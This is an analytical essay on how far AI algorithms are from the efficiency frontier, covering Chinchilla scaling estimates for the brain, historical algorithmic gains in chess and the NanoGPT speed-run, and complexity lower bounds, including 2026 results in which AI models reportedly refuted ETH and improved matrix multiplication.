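More than a third of the highest total comes from one item, which treats the brain as a network with too little data for its size. It relies on a 2022 result from DeepMind, which trained over 400 language models of different sizes and found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed amount of computation. DeepMind used this ratio to train a model called Chinchilla. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ data points. At one data point per second, it gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years, two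 million times fewer.

DeepMind's researchers also fitted a formula to their results. For a network with N parameters that reads D tokens,

prediction error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28.

The constant is the error that no network could avoid. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. With the brain's figures, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all of the avoidable error comes from the shortage of data. The network that reaches the same total error with the least training computation would have about 250 million parameters and be trained on about 8 billion tokens. Training it would take almost 50,000 times less computation than the brain uses, which is close to the 4.5 orders of magnitude that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Forethought.

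The result is hard to believe if taken literally. A network with 250 million parameters is a sixth of the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, whose stories often became incoherent. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula's 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the same figure for the brain. If the brain followed the formula, Chinchilla would already have been far more capable than a person in 2022, and it was not. The formula describes how well one kind of network predicts text, and people evidently learn much more from each data point than it allows.

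A second of experience may contain far more information than one token. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a lifetime of experience contains 10¹⁵ bits, about as much as the brain's synapses can store, and Cannell doubts that the match is a coincidence. At 10 bits a word, 10¹⁵ bits equal 10¹⁴ words. Using that number for D in the formula reduces the saving from almost 50,000 times to about eight times. That probably overcorrects, since most of what people see repeats what they have seen before. But a plausible change in how to count data points can remove nearly four of the five orders of magnitude in this item.

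Having many synapses and little data also makes sense for an animal with a short life. If experience is scarce and synapses take fairly few resources, a large network that learns a lot from each moment is better than a small one that needs more experience. The 250-million-parameter network would need 8 billion data points, which at one a second would take more than 250 years. It would use less computation than the brain but more data, so it would not be better on both counts. Forethought accepts that brains may follow a quite different rule from Chinchilla's, but considers it very plausible that they have too little data, since no animal can learn for thousands of years. An AI system could, which makes the low end of the range, a factor of ten, much easier to defend than the high end.

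### How far to trust the total

Forethought considers 14 orders of magnitude too high, partly because some gains may appear in the list twice, and lowers the upper end to 10. For example, people with the best genetic variants may be cleverer because their brains have a better learning algorithm, which is listed separately. Choosing more relevant material may also be counted twice, since it is part of improving the data.

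The highest total is also unlikely because it requires every item to be at its maximum. If the items were independent and every value in each range (in orders of magnitude) were equally likely, the total would average nine and exceed ten about a quarter of the time. Leaving out the item based on Chinchilla would reduce the full range from 4–14 to 3–9.

After including the gap between AI and human learning, Forethought arrives at a final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which it uses as the ceiling in its model of accelerating progress. At that ceiling, a system trained with a fixed amount of computation could be as capable as one that would need 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as much with the original software. Developers would not necessarily be able to cut the computation needed to train a system of human ability by the same factor. Ten orders of magnitude less than the computation in a human lifetime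 is 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one high-end chip performs in a tenth of a second. The calculation based on Chinchilla doesn't fit this interpretation well, because it measures how much computation a developer could save at the same ability.

Forethought calls its figures partly guesswork and says this range is an especially large source of uncertainty in its forecasts. It also notes that the largest measured gain in training efficiency is only about a factor of 100, for models at the level of GPT-2. That gain is in reaching an old level of ability with less computation, so it is weak evidence of how much more capable a system could become with the same computation.

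Cannell sees little room for AI to learn more efficiently than the brain. *Brain Efficiency* reports "no evidence here of brain learning inefficiency", and Cannell expects AI to learn more from the brain than the other way round. Part of the argument is a theoretical case in which a learner has enough memory for a million possible models of the world. Each bit of evidence rules out about half of them, which frees space to try new ones. The number of models the learner can test therefore grows in proportion to its computation, and its errors should fall predictably as that number rises. AI networks already improve at this kind of rate, and Cannell infers that brains do too and that both therefore belong to the best broad class of learners.

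But two learners in the same class can differ by a large constant factor. One could need a million times as much computation as the other to reach any given level of performance, even though both improve at the same rate. The argument also assumes that good models are spread evenly among all possible ones. If they are concentrated in some places, a learner that searches there can do better.

Cannell's own figures also show a large gap between AI and the brain. *Brain Efficiency* extrapolates from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and concludes that similar models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance. Cannell attributes much of this gap to redundant text and the lack of other senses, which better training could fix. Whatever the cause, such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the premise that AI is already close to the brain's frontier,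 at least in its use of data.

Better software may not be enough to close the gap. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that AI systems will probably find ways to learn from much less data, since people show that it is possible. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that for many skills the data do not exist yet. Much of what makes a good researcher or chip engineer has not been written down, and some of it depends on experiments that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months to get the first useful recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. If he is right, AI software could have room to improve by many orders of magnitude and still take years to reach its limits.

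## How far early AI algorithms were from the best

The argument's second premise is that AI algorithms are already near the frontier, or can only converge on it. One way to test this is to see how much programs for the same machines have improved over time. If a 30-year-old computer can run a much better program than anyone wrote for it when it was new, the programs of that time were far from the frontier.

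### Measuring a better algorithm

Researchers usually fix a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at naming objects in photographs, and measure how much less computation later methods need to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes this gain as f(C), where C is the computation the old method uses and C ÷ f(C) is the computation the new method needs to do equally well. If a new method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to do what used to take 10²⁰, the gain at that scale is 100.

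A gain may change with scale:

- **Better constants.** The new method saves the same factor at every size, as when a programmer makes each step run twice as fast.
- **Better scaling.** The saving grows with the size of the problem. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n saves a factor of ten on a list of ten names and a factor of a million on a list of a million. Faster ways of multiplying large matrices also belong here.
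- **New abilities.** The old method never reaches the new level, so no finite factor describes the gain. A program that predicts each word from only the previous five cannot use a name from the page before, however much text it has studied.

### Chess on a 1994 computer

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, worked out how little hardware a modern program would have needed to play as well as Deep Blue. A hardware overhang exists when computers could do much more than existing programs get out of them.

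Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between the chess program Stockfish 8, slowed-down versions of it and some older programs. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine in a game. Memory stayed the same, so the results may overstate how well the oldest machines would have played.

Kasparov's Elo rating was about 2,850. Stockfish 8 reached that rating at 68 million instructions a second. A 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994 could run 70 million, so with Stockfish 8 it could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. On an ordinary 1997 PC, Stockfish 8 would have had a rating of about 3,000, according to Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. A lead of 150 Elo points means winning about 70% of the available points in a match.

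Hippke estimated that the modern program needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation than 1990s programs to play at the same strength. The gap is smaller on the even slower machines of the 1980s, which can examine few positions with any program. Hippke suspected that further gains on old hardware would be small and that the total gain would stay below a factor of 1,000.

That guess may have been too cautious. Stockfish soon began to judge positions with a small neural network. Members of a chess forum gave untested estimates of what the new version could do in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2020). One put it at 2,400 Elo when it examines only 500 to 1,000 positions, which would be at least 500 points above the best dedicated chess computers. Another suspected that something similar could run on computers from the 1960s.

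Another example besides chess is SAT, the general form of the switch-setting problem. Gwern cites a 2020 comparison in which new SAT programs running on old computers beat old programs running on new ones.

### Images and text

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet recognized images much better than earlier methods. By 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation, according to a study that Gundlach and colleagues review. They also discuss the best-known estimate for language models, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

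Later estimates measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) studies small models trained on the same data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the cost of running a model after training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least training computation so far.

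| What became more efficient | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an image network to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| Training a small language model on fixed data | 2019–2026 | about 30× | 1.6× |
| Running language models | – | – | about 3× |
| Catching up with a given capability | – | – | about 60× |

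In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes notes that three well-known estimates each imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. One of them is for running models, however, so their near agreement may be partly luck.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the yearly gain at several-fold, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gain may come from better training data, which would still count as software progress in Forethought's sense but would not show that the learning algorithms had been poor.

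The cost of training GPT-2 gives a simple check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on it in 2019. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, about 600 times less (quoted in Willison 2026). Gundlach estimates that hardware became roughly ten times cheaper per FLOP between 2019 and 2024. That leaves a factor of about 60 for software and data, or a factor of about 1.8 per year.

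### A few large changes

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether many small inventions could add up to a 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern features from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most features reduced computation by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the full set of changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Including inventions they did not test, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

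The rest of the historical gain appears only at larger scales. For training runs the size of those in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain. A factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM, a network that processes text in order and keeps a running summary, with the transformer, which has direct access to all earlier words. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla result on how to balance a network's size against its data. Everything else together contributes less than a factor of three. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

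The transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold for training runs the size of those in 2017.

This makes the measured pace of progress depend on which algorithm is the starting point. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubles whenever computation grows tenfold. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so tenfold growth takes some 20 months. If nobody had invented anything since the transformer, algorithms would still seem to become twice as efficient every 20 months when measured against the LSTM, but would show no improvement when measured against the transformer.

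These findings have mixed implications for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. Any part of the past gain that came from increasingly large training runs would not continue. But a company that found a successor to the transformer could use it immediately at today's scale, and the last such change brought a gain of almost two orders of magnitude at the scale of its time. Cannell's claim that many small improvements will run out is compatible with either outcome.

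### The NanoGPT speed-run

The clearest record of progress on fixed hardware comes from a public competition, the NanoGPT speed-run. Contestants try to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a text-prediction loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. At that loss, the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 27 equally likely tokens.

| Date | Record time | Speed-up since the start |
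|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds | 33× |
| October 2026, before the latest record | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400× |

The starting program was plain, so part of this progress was catching up with existing techniques. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work another 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Most of the inventions came late, but an early one, a training method called Muon, was later used in large models such as Kimi K2. Gundlach warns that other tricks work only for small networks.

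A newer contest, for a different kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data, also began with a lot of room for improvement. Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026) report in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* that training time on one chip fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds.

In its July analysis, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% cut in the NanoGPT record time took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. That cost stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, though METR doubted that it would hold over a wider range. No single contribution in that period saved more than 8%.

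The latest record broke this pattern. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, describes using the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of the tokens that follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Bible, the hints raise the probability that the network typically gives the correct next token from 1%–3% to 83%–97%. Most of the benefit, however, comes from more ordinary phrases.

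At METR's rate, cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds would have taken about 2,800 hours of work, more than the 1,650 hours METR estimated everyone had spent on the competition up to April.

The hardware was the same, but the new method uses far more text than the network trains on. It therefore partly substitutes data for computation, as some of the learners in the previous section did. The competition also scores only text prediction, and a table of common phrases may not help a model to reason.

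### Improvements that AI systems found

AI systems have begun to help with this kind of work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to decide which to keep. METR mentions it among the systems that have sped up kernels, the small programs that do the basic arithmetic on AI chips.

By April 2026, four NanoGPT records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR judged all four fairly shallow, though one system found that one of the program's settings had been having no effect, an error people had missed for months.

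METR then let six AI models work alone on the March version of the program, spending up to $10,000 on a single run. The two oldest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no improvements that held up when METR checked them. Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, improvements that would have cost $2,500 to $3,750 in human work. The competition's maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments.

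Newer models do better. The AI company Prime Intellect runs a version of the contest in which participants try to use as few training steps as possible and may change little besides the method for adjusting the network's connections. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models that started from a program needing 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The models had no internet access, and Prime Intellect found that none of them produced a fundamentally new method.

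Some reported gains are larger. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes an automated system that made the training of another small language model 1.3 times faster than the previous best. According to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, Anthropic found that Claude could speed up training code about 52-fold. That figure depends on how slow the original code was. Recursive's smaller gain is better evidence about the frontier, because its system started from a program that others had already worked hard to improve.

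### Do programmers soon exhaust a machine?

The chess results contradict the game-console analogy in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which implies that such gains should be small on any machine that has been around for a few years. Chess programmers in 1994 were skilled and competed fiercely, yet their programs used at least 100 times more computation than necessary. They could compare their work only with one another's, so they couldn't tell how much better it could be. Game developers were in the same position. They also had little reason to keep improving a game engine after players had moved on to the next console, so the best games for an old console may fall well short of what it could run.

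The analogy works better for tasks that need a minimum amount of memory or speed. Cannell's example, the Atari 2600, has only 128 bytes of working memory, too few for any modern game. Hippke makes the same point about running a self-driving car on an Atari. But today's hardware probably doesn't rule out human-level thought in this way. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, one high-end chip is already fast enough, though it may not have enough memory.

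Cannell could also make a better argument from chess than from consoles. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers. A program that could beat Kasparov on a 1994 desktop was possible in 1994, but finding it took much more computing power than chess programmers had then. An AI system improving its own software on a fixed set of chips would have to run its experiments on those chips too, so even if large gains are possible, they may take a long time.

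Cannell also claims that nobody has found a dramatically better alternative to neural networks. That remains true of general-purpose AI, but the transformer and the LSTM it replaced are both neural networks, so the claim leaves room for gains of several hundredfold from better kinds of neural network.

Combining a network with something else can also help, as Brunborg's table did. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reports on a text compression contest, which rewards good prediction because the better a program predicts text, the less space it needs to store it. A program using only a transformer shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 105 megabytes in about a week on two of Nvidia's B200 chips. The leading program reached 89 megabytes in two days on four ordinary processor cores. All twelve programs ahead of the pure transformer combined a neural network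 with hand-built methods.

### Why past gains cannot locate the frontier

Measured efficiency gains show the minimum by which an early algorithm fell short of the best possible one. The chess programs of the 1990s were at least 100 times less efficient than the best possible ones, because programs that much more efficient now exist. The same reasoning applies to the language models of 2012, but it can't show how far today's methods are from the best, because past gains would look the same whether the remaining room for improvement were a factor of ten or ten billion.

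A slowdown is an unreliable sign that the frontier is near. In 2025 a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled thinking that the competition had run out of improvements when the record reached about three minutes, a 15-fold gain. In May 2026 three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). Five months later the record was twelve times faster. People had been running out of one kind of idea, while a much larger gain was available from processors that nobody was using.

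The usual measures also miss new abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi discusses figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Text prediction alone would suggest that OpenAI was close to a limit during years when its models learned to solve much harder problems.

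Steady progress is also weak evidence that the frontier is far away. Gundlach thinks training could improve by several more orders of magnitude before levelling off, but also expects the NanoGPT record to hit a limit eventually. If AI learning is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, as Forethought estimates, gains of threefold a year would close the gap in a little over eight years. Until then, the measurements would look the same whether progress was going to stop at the brain's level or continue far past it. Only a proof that also covers untried methods could show that progress must stop somewhere.

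## What a lower bound proves, and what fell in 2026

Some proofs cover even methods that no one has tried. One of the simplest is about sorting, which also shows how an algorithm can get around such a proof.

### Sorting by comparison

Suppose someone has to arrange n books by weight, using a balance that shows which of two books is heavier. No two books weigh the same. A counting argument gives the least number of weighings that can guarantee the right order:

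1. The books can start in any of n! orders, where n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1.
2. Each weighing has two possible results, so k weighings can produce at most 2^k different sequences of results.
3. If two starting orders produced the same sequence, the sorter would rearrange the books identically in both cases and get at least one of them wrong.
4. Each starting order therefore needs its own sequence, so 2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!).

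Ten books have 3,628,800 possible orders. Twenty-one weighings can produce only 2,097,152 different sequences of results, too few to distinguish every order, so no method can guarantee to sort ten books in fewer than 22 weighings. Merge insertion never needs more than 22, so no method can have a better worst case for ten books. For a million items, the same argument gives a lower bound of about 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort, a standard method from the 1940s, needs at most 19 million.

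Yet a computer can sort a million six-digit numbers without comparing any of them. It deals the numbers into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles in order, and repeats this for each remaining digit from right to left. This takes six million placements. The proof does not apply because each placement has ten possible results instead of two.

In October 2026, faster algorithms got around two other bounds of this kind. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and standard methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the distance between every pair of n places in a network, and standard methods take about n³. Researchers had proved that no algorithm limited to certain kinds of step, such as comparing the lengths of paths, could do better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026)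 solves the problems in about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Its method, which Anthropic's model Claude discovered, converts the numbers into a network without lengths and counts the triangles in it, so it never takes the steps that the older proofs assumed.

The savings are tiny. For a trillion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 2% less than n², and n would have to reach 2^1250 before the new method halved the work. Within six weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM, also faster than n², and extended it to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms.

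### What a bound leaves open

The sorting bound is unconditional, meaning it relies on no unproved assumption. Nobody has proved unconditionally that 3-SAT, the switch-setting problem, takes more than polynomial time. In 2025 a journal published a supposed proof that it takes exponential time, but Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

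Researchers therefore rely on conditional lower bounds, which they prove by translating one problem into another. If every 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a map-colouring problem, then a fast colouring method would also solve 3-SAT quickly, so colouring must be hard if 3-SAT is.

Most bounds also concern the worst case. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, although they fail on some real problems.

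A problem can be hard to solve exactly but easy to solve approximately. In 3-SAT, each condition fails for only one of the eight settings of its three switches, so setting the switches at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. But the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some setting meets every condition.

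In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a much broader result of this type, the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, even when 99% of the equations can be satisfied, satisfying just 1% is NP-hard. For many optimisation problems, this means no polynomial-time method can approximate the answer better than the best known methods do, unless P equals NP.

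Finally, we may learn little about actual running times from a bound on how they grow. In the 1970s Leonid Levin described an algorithm with the best possible growth rate for any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs every program side by side, gives each program of b bits 1/2^b of the time, and checks their outputs. If the best program has b bits and takes t steps, Levin's algorithm takes roughly 2^b × t steps. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰¹ times slower. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, discusses these overheads and notes that people solve many such problems without knowing how hard they are in principle.

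### The argument from hard design problems

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have long argued that NP-hard problems would stop self-improvement early. An AI system that redesigns itself has to lay out circuits, which involves a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of points). It also has to assign values to a processor's few very fast storage slots. Values that a program needs at the same time must go in different slots, just as neighbouring countries on a map need different colours. Both problems are NP-hard. If P differs from NP in a strong enough sense, they take exponential time, so even a much faster machine could handle only slightly larger ones, and each round of redesign would gain very little.

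Walsh (2016) gives a general version of the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Even exponential growth in computing power is not enough for problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and no amount of power makes an undecidable problem decidable.

One reply is that engineers need good designs, not perfect ones. For points on a flat surface, a method from 1976 always finds a round trip at most 50% longer than the shortest, and modern programs usually come within a few per cent. Perfect answers are sometimes possible too. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a route for a laser through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Real problems also have structure that makes them easier. A compiler, the program that translates code for a processor, can find the best colouring in polynomial time if it first rewrites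 the code so that each variable receives a value only once. Other parts of memory management remain hard.

Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI mostly uses rules of thumb, but points out that there are also limits to how good these rules can be. The results on approximation confirm this, but they do not show where the limits lie relative to human intelligence. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, and little reason to think that the limit must be far beyond it.

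Human engineers also face NP-hardness, and they have improved chips enormously despite it. To show that an AI system could improve them only slightly more, the argument would need evidence that current designs are already close to the best possible, and NP-hardness does not provide it. Naam's argument about building minds, which Gwern quotes, has the same weakness, because no theorem implies that the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence.

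### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was a standard way to say that P and NP differ in a strong sense. By August 2026 the fastest known method for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n switches, or 2^(0.386n), according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). ETH allows better methods to lower the 0.386, but not to bring it arbitrarily close to zero. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it as follows: there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even with an extra polynomial factor.

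OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the same date for the discovery of its core algorithm, which Claude made without human input. OpenAI also had its proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in

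2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n) steps,

where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm turns the problem into a network of K tables that share bits and must agree on every shared bit. Because checking all the combinations directly would take exponential time, the algorithm rewrites the checks as sums and differences of simpler expressions, merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each additional level squares the K that the algorithm can handle, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent by about √2. The exponent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K), which produces the square root in the running time.

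This happens far too slowly to be useful. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's published bound beats older methods for general 3-SAT only above about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) switches. Majdoddin's improvements lower that threshold to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), a number with 2.6 billion digits. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms cannot beat the older methods below about 2^6000 switches, so a practical method would need a different idea.

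P versus NP remains open because the new running time is still far from polynomial. With a million switches and C equal to 1, the exponent is about 970,000, compared with 60 for an algorithm that takes n³ steps. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the speedup to all of NP. If a machine that always guessed correctly could solve a problem in t steps, an ordinary computer can solve it in 2^(C × t × log log t ÷ √log t) steps.

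Hundreds of conditional lower bounds assumed ETH and lost their support. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of them hold in slightly weaker form under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The table compares how low the exponent could go under each hypothesis.

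| Problem | Under ETH, the exponent grows at least like | Under SH, it cannot be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n switches | n | n^0.99 |
| Colouring a network of n points with three colours | n | n^0.99 |
| Shortest round trip through n points on a flat surface | √n | n^0.49 |
| Choosing one point from each row of a k × k grid so that all the chosen points are linked | k log k | k^0.99 |

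The last row loses the most, because SH does not distinguish between exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. Some problems did not get a faster algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that if a solution has to form one connected piece, a natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n switches instead of n. The new algorithms save a factor of less than √log n in the exponent, too little to offset the extra log n.

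The refutation therefore does little to help a self-improving AI system with its hard design problems. With a million switches, n^0.99 is still about 870,000, and neither 2^870,000 nor 2^1,000,000 steps are feasible. But anyone who used ETH as a premise was relying on a false statement, and SH is unproven.

### Multiplying numbers and finding frequencies

Experts had misjudged a limit like this before. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as in the school method. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at Kolmogorov's seminar, soon found a faster way. Multiplying 47 by 63 normally takes four single-digit multiplications, but three smaller products are enough:

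- 4 × 6 = 24
- 7 × 3 = 21
- (4 + 7) × (6 + 3) = 99, and 99 − 24 − 21 = 54

The answer is 2,400 + 540 + 21 = 2,961. Using the same trick on the halves of n-digit numbers, then on the halves of those halves, and so on, takes about n^1.585 steps. By 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced this to n log n, which most experts believed to be the best possible. OpenAI's *Breaking the O(n log n) barrier in integer multiplication* (2026) reduced it slightly further. A summary reproduced in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* calls this probably the most shocking result of the October release, because very few people would have predicted that the barrier could be broken.

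Fast multiplication depends on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. James Cooley and John Tukey published the standard fast method in 1965, and it also takes about n log n steps for n samples. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes n(log n)^(1−δ) steps for a very small δ. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) raised δ to about 0.00302. With that δ, if the two methods' constant factors are equal, the new one takes about 1% fewer steps for a billion samples, and halving the steps would require an n with roughly 10⁹⁹ digits. Aaronson did not expect anyone to use such a method in practice, but thought the ideas behind the October results would eventually have practical value.

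The first improvement was much smaller than what proved possible. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes about n√log n operations, and no fewer, in the standard model of linear circuits, which add values and multiply them by constants, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026). For a billion samples, log n is about 30 and √log n is about 5.5, so the potential saving grew from 1% to more than fivefold, ignoring constants. Like the sorting bound, this lower bound applies to only one kind of machine.

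### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication matters more to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps, because each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 for large matrices. Further work brought it down to 2.376 by 1990, but only to 2.371 by 2026. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

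In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof did not construct an algorithm, but Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied one. The central trick obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications:

1. The aim is to multiply one polynomial, A, by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_(c+1).
2. Multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. Multiplying by z just shifts a polynomial by one place.
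3. Shift each result one place further than the one before and add them all up. The terms in between cancel, leaving AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1).
4. If c is large enough, these two pieces do not overlap, so the algorithm can read off AP₁ and use the differences to work out the other products one by one.
5. The gap between the two pieces has room for the middle part of one more product, AQ. The algorithm gets it almost free by adding one coefficient of Q to each difference.

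By repeating this in many variables, Pass obtains matrix multiplication algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 2.25.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that no combination of the ingredients in its version of the proof can bring the exponent below 9/4, but other ingredients might have. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI ruled this out in November by proving that every method needs about n^2.25 arithmetic operations.

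For n = 10,000, n³ is 10¹² and n^2.25 is 10⁹, a thousandfold difference. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps, a constant C of 1,000 would erase that gain. If C were a trillion, the new method would beat the school method only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows, and each matrix would contain over 10³² numbers. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. The older exponent of 2.371 also suggested a gain of about 300-fold at n = 10,000, but it never made AI chips faster because its constants were too large.

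### How well experts judged the limits

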